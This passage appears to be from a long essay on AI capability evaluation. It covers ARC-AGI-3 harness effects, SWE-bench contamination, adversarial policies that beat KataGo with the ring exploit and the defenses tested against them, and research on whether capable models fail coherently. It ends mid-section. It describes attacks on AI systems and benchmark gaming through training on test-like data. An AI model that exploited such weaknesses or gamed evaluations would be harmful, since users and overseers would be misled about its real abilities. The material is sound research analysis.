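The scoring also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is

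(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, with later levels counting for more. The human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1% for the level. ARC Prize planned to stop a model at five times the human number, where a completed level is worth 4%. A model with a total under 1% has therefore failed at least three-quarters of the levels, by weight.

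The squaring penalizes trial and error, with good reason. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) had tested a simple program on six preview games. It kept a map of the states it had visited, worked through the untried actions and learned nothing, yet it typically solved 30 of 52 levels and did much better than agents built on leading language models. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that counting actions captures several kinds of efficiency in one number, including the efficient use of data, time and computation. That overstates what the count measures, because a model can compute for any length of time between actions without losing points.

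People solved every game. The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in May ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they failed. The most common fault was noticing small effects without connecting them. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never inferred that copying the target picture required lining up the container and then pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as Breakout and chose its moves on that basis.

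Six months later, models were finishing nearly all of the games. The table gives scores on the third version with ARC Prize's standard harness and with a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing memory.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
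| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The figure for Fable 5.2 is the one given in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) when the model was released. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's December 4 results put it slightly higher, at 81.2%.

### What the harness changed

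The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember. With the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, and its reasoning disappears after each action. With the developer's features, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the reasoning carries over between actions, and the software summarizes old material when the conversation gets long.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair as long as people report them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar gap, scoring 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

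OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra said that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%, and people compared this with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. The older model's score came from the standard harness, and the newer model's from one with memory features. But roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the jump came from the model, so the article's headline overstates the harness's role. The newer model scored 55 points higher than the older one on the standard harness and 62 points higher with the memory features. Switching harness added 31 points to the older model's score and 37 to the newer one's.

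ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the adapter probably helped mainly by keeping a usable record of the game so far. The adapter runs were also faster, and used about half as many tokens on the games Astra solved with both setups. Apparently, much of Astra's work on the standard harness was rediscovering what it had already found out.

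Some of the low scores therefore measured how well a model plays when it loses its reasoning after every move and has only a notepad to rely on. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a truly general system should cope with it. The first reason is good, but the second is less convincing because the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

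In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema, which does much more than preserve memory, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. It scored 99% on the 25 public games using Claude Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 for games where Opus 4.8 did badly. Opus 4.8 on its own had scored about 1.5% on the standard test, which uses different games.

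Opus 4.8 lacked part of the ability the test measures, because it had to be told how to investigate. Zeng and colleagues supplied the idea of treating each game as a small science project. A harness can also contain knowledge of particular games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Schema is clearly more general than that harness, since one procedure handled all 25 games, but its developers could study those games while they built it.

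By September, a model could devise such a procedure itself. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, listing objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate run that allowed code, it wrote its own maze solver and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. In the spring, models had been limited partly by the harness and partly by their inability to organize an investigation. Better memory features have since removed much of the harness's limitation, and newer models can organize an investigation themselves.

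### Whether the tests measured a real limit

When models fail a test and later pass it, they may have gained an ability they lacked. The test may also never have measured that ability, and developers may have found a way to score well without it.

Some researchers took the early failures as evidence of a structural limit. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that neural networks have no built-in tendency to recombine what they know systematically, and cites their persistent difficulty with ARC as a result this predicts. The paper appeared in March, and four months later Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the second version of ARC. Anyone who counts the failures as evidence for this limit has to count the successes against it. Saying that ARC doesn't test systematic reasoning would avoid this, but then the failures wouldn't be evidence either.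 The paper does allow that added techniques can make up for what the architecture lacks, and training models to reason at length may be one of them. If so, the claim could still be true of networks without such techniques, but it wouldn't apply to the systems people actually build.

The recorded games are the best evidence that the models really improved. In May, models could not connect two effects that they had noticed separately, but in September Astra was writing down rules that connected them. It also learned quickly. With the adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and 51.7% fewer on average. (The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten.) Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model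 understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

There is also evidence that some of the scores came from practice. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, on nothing but ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. After about four hours of training and solving on a single chip, it had solved 76% of the first version's public test puzzles, about as many as o3's cheaper run had solved on a different set. The network can't do anything else, and in Chollet's formula it had a lot of experience, *E*, with this sort of puzzle, which the score doesn't account for. It scored only 17% on the second version.

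The large models also seem to have trained on ARC material. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models used the right colors in their reasoning although nobody had told them which number stood for which color. They must have learned the code from ARC material in their training data. The format was therefore no longer new to them, though they had not necessarily seen the test puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

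The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. Witness scores for Astra, which did far better than Opus 5 on ARC, would be useful.

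I think the third version measured a real limit, though a narrower one than the name ARC-AGI suggests. The early models couldn't learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from a few dozen moves, and current ones can. Practice with the format surely helped, but it doesn't easily explain near-perfect scores on hidden games whose rules differ from one another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That objection holds against treating the scores as a measure of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

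GPT-6.2 Astra's other results support this. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained of odd questions and repeated steps in long tasks, and that the model did no better than its predecessor on a coding index. Mowshowitz finds the model good at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. In an ARC game, the model has to work out what ends the level. A user's goal is harder to confirm, because the user may not have stated it fully and no level ends when the model gets it right.

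ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of ARC-AGI in early 2027, which will test whether models can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Models will probably score badly at first, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models fail. A low initial score will therefore show that such tasks still exist, but it will reveal very little about how long models will keep failing them.

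### Scores that overstate ability

Contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, then the most widely quoted test of programming ability, and stopped reporting its scores on it.

The benchmark has 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct if the changed program passes a set of tests. The name includes "Verified" because OpenAI had paid programmers to screen the problems in 2024. For the audit, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its models often failed, had engineers review them again, and judged 59.4% of them flawed. Typically, the tests rejected working solutions, either because they required details such as a particular function name or because they checked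 for features that the description never mentioned.

These flaws by themselves make models look worse than they are. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for all 82 reject every reasonable solution, a model can't score much above 84% without cheating.

Contamination is one way to get past that ceiling. The problems and their original solutions are on the public internet, and OpenAI found that leading models from several companies could reproduce from memory some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the function name the tests require, even though nothing in the description suggests it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean better recall instead of better programming.

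The two faults push the score in opposite directions, and the score alone doesn't show how far they cancel out. A score of 80% might understate a model's programming ability, or overstate it because the model memorized some answers. ARC Prize's hidden games protect against memorized answers but not against practice with the format. New problems protect against both until developers train on similar ones.

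### The exchange in *Nature*

In 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Their evidence included success on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that such claims confuse good performance on particular tasks with general intelligence and weaken the original meaning of "AGI".

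Benchmarks are easy to game. For example, people reported that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although it relied on conversational tricks and inexpert judges. Evidence from ARC and SWE-bench Verified also supports the claim that developers increasingly train on benchmarks or on data that closely resemble them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to the original meaning of AGI is weaker. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition sets a far higher standard than any benchmark but judges an agent only by its performance, regardless of how it gets its results. They also argue that behavior alone can't show whether a system has the right underlying processes. For example, pigeons in a 1964 study learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly.

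But researchers find out what pigeons can't do by giving them other tasks and observing more behavior. The reply's main evidence about language models also comes from behavior. People and models often agreed when they rated the reliability of news sources, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. That difference is real, but researchers found it by looking at what the models did in harder cases, so it counts against relying on a single kind of test.

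Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about whether a system is generally intelligent, because the estimate is a forecast that depends on costs and on how fast companies change how they work, as well as on what AI can do.

The reply also includes a much more relevant medical example. Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that models stayed accurate on medical questions when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. The accuracy without the inputs suggests that the models were using something other than the medical evidence, much as Clever Hans read faces. The high scores did not reveal this, and the researchers discovered it only by changing the test.

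## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An opponent who wants to win has reason to look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In 2022, researchers trained a program, called an adversary, to look for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

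KataGo is far stronger than people in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He explained the handicap by saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin won two of the three games, but according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he couldn't say with confidence that he would do so consistently.

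### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the best next move and the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With no search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

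Wang and colleagues built the adversary in a similar way but trained it on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It started by playing random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions once it was winning often enough. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned moves that worked against KataGo, whether or not they would work against other opponents.

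The researchers' first adversary exploited a scoring rule. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules used in KataGo's training. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the board.

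More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't fix the flaw. The second adversary won 41 of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 36 of 50 at ten million, a setting that can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

### How the ring forms

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all of it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

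The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary wins. The adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring, when the game is already lost. Seven of the eight wins that the website lists against KataGo with 4,096 visits were by more than 100 points.

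David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer, every point on the board receives information mainly from the points next to it. Information about the far end of a group has to travel stone by stone. Wu thinks the network counts liberties by passing a running total along the group, with each stone adding the liberties beside it.

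The total stops at the end of a line of stones, so the count is right, but in a ring it can go around again and count the same liberties twice. A ring with 6 liberties might seem to have 12 after two laps and 18 after three, and a group with 18 liberties is rarely in danger. A person avoids this mistake by remembering where the count began. The network would need a more complicated method to do the same, and training did little to teach it one because large, vulnerable rings are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in less than 0.1% of ordinary games.

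Wu tested part of this by editing positions. The error appeared when he added the connection that closed a ring and disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared a position that contained a ring with one that didn't, where the two differed by a single stone. The network's internal signals were fairly similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. These tests show that the ring causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation that the error comes from a convolutional network trained on too few examples of rings.

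### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. It won those games with the same kind of ring, even though it predicted both programs' moves as if they were KataGo's. One of the researchers, a weak amateur who had beaten the adversary, pointed out on LessWrong that a person who won 3.5% of games against the human world number one would rank among the world's top 250.

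People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on an online Go server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Pelrine also won after giving the KataGo bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Three years later, the world's best player needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo with ordinary play.

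Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt, which is closed to outsiders. A commenter in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions that a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, succeeded.

### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program because a real attacker would adapt to the defense.

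Wu had already begun the first defense, giving KataGo practice with rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions based on the adversary's strategy, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had practiced more than twice as much.

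The second defense consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the first defense.

For the third, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can draw information directly from any other. If the only problem was that the convolutional network had to pass totals from neighbor to neighbor, this change should have solved it. The team trained the new program from scratch through self-play and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits.

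The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

| Defense | Kind of attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, last adversary in the series | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, separately trained adversary | ring | 512 | 81% |
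| Arms race, separately trained adversary | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack works differently: KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters in normal games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

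The defenses made KataGo harder to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the arms race almost never won once KataGo searched more deeply. But attacking still took fairly little computation. That adversary used less than 5% as much as the program it attacked, and the last adversary in the series used 26%. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

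### Why patching known attacks was not enough

Wu explained the problem in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defenses. Fights around a ring vary in many ways, including the ring's size, how many liberties each group has, whether the inner group can survive, and whether the ring contains another. The number of combinations grows exponentially. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them to learn from. It rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over well enough. A new adversary only needs to find one kind of ring that was missing from the practice positions.

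People find the differences between these rings subtle and all of them about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn the defense when somebody explains it. KataGo trained on far more examples than any novice would need and still did not learn the general rule.

After nine rounds of the arms race, KataGo could still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. It lost to new variations. This counts against a LessWrong commenter's earlier idea that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this when the attack moved to another corner, and so on forever.

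Blocking a known attack takes little computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, if attacks can be produced faster. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is under attack, so that an adversary no longer faces a fixed target.

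### The weakness in 2025 and 2026

Because the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that punishes its mistakes. Later work suggests that self-play isn't the whole cause either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. They then had each network play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The purely convolutional network lost to the attack in 70% of games.

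The weakness has appeared in a network without convolution and in one trained without self-play. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a shortage of training examples is probably the main cause. The evidence is not conclusive, since a small network tested from positions that already contain a ring might lose for other reasons.

Ju and colleagues' other network alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and lost to the attack in only 24% of games. This suggests that a network's design can make it much less vulnerable. But they tested it only against the original adversary, which had also stopped winning against KataGo after the first defense. A newly trained adversary might do much better.

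KataGo released a transformer-based network in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it analyzes games better and misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published the results of training a new adversary against it. Shin's wins don't show whether the network has the weakness either, because he avoided fighting and protected his head start. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited attacks on KataGo as evidence that superhuman programs are imperfect, and Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The trick is harder to use than it was in 2022, but there is no good evidence that it has stopped working.

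### Average and worst cases

A Go program's rating measures its average-case performance, meaning how well it does against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against whichever opponent is hardest for it. If opponent *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ* and the program beats that opponent with probability *wᵢ*, then

average case = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*

worst case = the smallest *wᵢ*

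A rare opponent hardly affects a program's average results but can determine its worst case. If large rings come up in 0.1% of ordinary games, losing all of those games would lower a program's overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so its rating and its results in training would barely change. But the adversary can bring about a ring in almost every game. An amateur who knows the trick can also predict that KataGo will overrate its chances when it has a large ring, so KataGo is not efficient relative to that amateur in those positions.

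Every Go program must have some weakness, because the game is too complex for perfect play. People were surprised that amateurs could learn to exploit this one. Go also seemed a favorable setting for defending a program against such attacks, because each player has a limited set of legal moves and self-play already trains the program against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

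*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) argues against the assumption that such vulnerabilities disappear once a system is capable enough. KataGo is a clear counterexample, but it doesn't show that every very capable system has a weakness people can exploit. Wang and colleagues themselves say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Whether a general system would fall for it

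KataGo has no memory of earlier losses to the same trick, and nobody can warn it in words. A more general system, such as a language model, could follow a warning about rings or write a short program to count their liberties. After one loss or one good explanation, it would probably recover from this trap much faster than KataGo did.

Noticing the trap the first time is harder. KataGo reconsiders its moves by searching, but the search relies on the same network that misjudges rings, which is probably why even ten million visits often weren't enough. A general system could have the same problem if it relied on its faulty judgment to check its own answers. It would need an independent check, which in Go could mean counting the liberties of a group that looks safe. It can't check everything this way, and it has little reason to check an answer when its confidence is above 99%. An attacker could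 also train against the system with its checks on and look for errors the checks miss. Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

Some people object that the adversary had an unfair amount of access to KataGo. One LessWrong commenter imagined somebody querying a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and thought it "pretty borderline" whether that person would really be the one beating Carlsen. This is a fair point about who deserves credit for the win. Finding the weakness did take a lot of access, although the adversary could not see the network's weights. But the trick also worked on programs the adversary had never queried, and Pelrine needed only the records of the adversary's games to use it.

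A company's public model is exposed to this kind of attack because many people can query it and it doesn't change between updates. People facing a hostile superintelligence would find such an attack much harder, since they probably wouldn't have a fixed copy to practice on. The Go results are therefore a better reason to worry about the AI systems people rely on than to hope a simple trick would stop a dangerous one.

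People knew that Go programs misjudged rings for a year or more before anyone turned the error into a reliable way to win. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the misjudgment was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had found it in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo as well as KataGo. KataGo has been public since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. The lack of earlier exploits is therefore less reassuring than it may seem.

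The flaw hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games. It matters much more where an attacker could gain from exploiting it, as in automated trading, one of the examples Wang and colleagues give. Years of trouble-free use are weak evidence that such a system is secure, because most users aren't looking for ways to make it fail. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can exploit it in all of them.

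## Whether capable models fail consistently or at random

The Go program KataGo misjudges large rings of stones in the same way game after game, which is why an attacker can exploit the flaw. Language models often err less predictably, getting a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Which kind of error will be more common in highly capable systems matters for safety. A system that steadily pursued a goal its developers never intended, like the hypothetical paperclip maximizer, could plan around their attempts to stop it. Random failures could still do great harm, but the harm would resemble an industrial accident.

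### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued that many fears about superintelligence depend on an unstated assumption that a more intelligent machine will also be more coherent. A machine is coherent if its behavior fits the pursuit of one fixed goal. He suspected the opposite, that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, their behavior tends to depend on small details of the prompt or on chance, and they are rarely pursuing some other clear goal.

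To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, judging how well a single set of goals could explain what each one did. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

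The survey is weak evidence about AI. The raters agreed closely about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein, who knew all the raters personally, called the survey a pilot and suggested that the result might instead reflect people's failure to understand the plans of more intelligent creatures. A crow would then seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because more of its behavior puzzles us.

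Even if the pattern is real, less coherent agents may be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability grew tenfold while that share fell from 80% to 40%, effective capability would still grow fivefold. The LessWrong user Jakub therefore thought it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Another LessWrong user remarked that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, but it is far more capable.

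### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey's opinions with measurements of AI models. They did the research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that repeats, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

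error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over a set of questions and divide it by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes exactly the same errors every time. A value close to 1 means its average answer is nearly right and almost all of the error comes from variation around that average.

Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25%. If its successor has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, total error falls to 0.10 but error-incoherence rises to 50%, even though both kinds of error have decreased. For the same reason, the growth of METR's time horizons doesn't contradict the hot mess theory, though one commenter thought it did.

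For multiple-choice questions, one can write each answer as a list of probabilities. If *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model's answer on one attempt and *f̄* is its average answer, then with squared distances

average of |*f* − *y*|² = |*f̄* − *y*|² + average of |*f* − *f̄*|²

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table applies this to a model that answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. The options are A to D, and A is correct.

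| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B, C and D ten times each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A 15 times, C 15 times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 27 times, C 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last row has the highest error-incoherence, although the model made the same mistake all three times. Whenever a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, this version of the measure equals the share of attempts it got right. High error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model occasionally makes one particular mistake, as well as that its mistakes differ.

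Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on log probabilities, but reported similar results with squared distances and a simple right-or-wrong score.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the changed program passed. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

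Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the team grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones got more answers right. When the team removed the answer options from the safety questions, there was no right answer from which to measure bias, but the answers still varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

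The effect of model size was mixed. On the easiest MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent in their errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. The team explains the difference by measuring how fast each part of the error shrinks. If a model has *N* parameters, squared bias falls roughly as *N*^(−*a*) and variance as *N*^(−*b*), so

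variance / bias² ∝ *N*^(*a* − *b*)

Error-incoherence therefore rises with size whenever variance shrinks more slowly than squared bias. Suppose both start at 0.10 and a larger model halves the squared bias. If the variance falls to 0.025, error-incoherence drops from 50% to 33%. If the variance falls only to 0.08, error-incoherence rises to 62%. Squared bias fell at similar rates on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

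A clearer trend came from small networks that the team trained to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a surface. The surface was a smooth valley, much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned from examples of good steps, then had to produce their own, each building on the ones before. As the networks got larger, they ended closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

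Combining attempts made errors less incoherent. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, and the measurements matched this. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.05, its error-incoherence is 50% on single answers but 9% on averages of ten. Meyerson and colleagues relied on the same principle to complete a million moves by voting. It works poorly for agents acting in the world, because an action such as sending an email takes effect on the first attempt, before it can be averaged with others.

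### Whether larger models are more incoherent

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued on LessWrong that the abstract was misleading about these results. The abstract emphasized that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but the results were mixed and, in RobertM's view, leaned the other way. For Gemma 3, another family of open models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

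RobertM also rejected the inference from the small networks, arguing that a small network misses the bottom of the valley because it isn't good enough at the task, not because it is pursuing a different goal. Its bias is therefore weak evidence about the kind of bias that people fear in a superintelligence. This objection is strong, because the finding that larger networks lose their bias quickly shows that they became more competent, and a network trained toward a harmful goal would become more competent too.

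One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and were revising the work. The revised paper replaces "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, with "error-incoherence", but keeps the sentence about several settings. In the revised blog post, which goes further, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of long reasoning their most robust finding. They originally presented the results as evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, but now call them "a piece of evidence", and they have added a paragraph on the limits of the method.

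### What the measure leaves out

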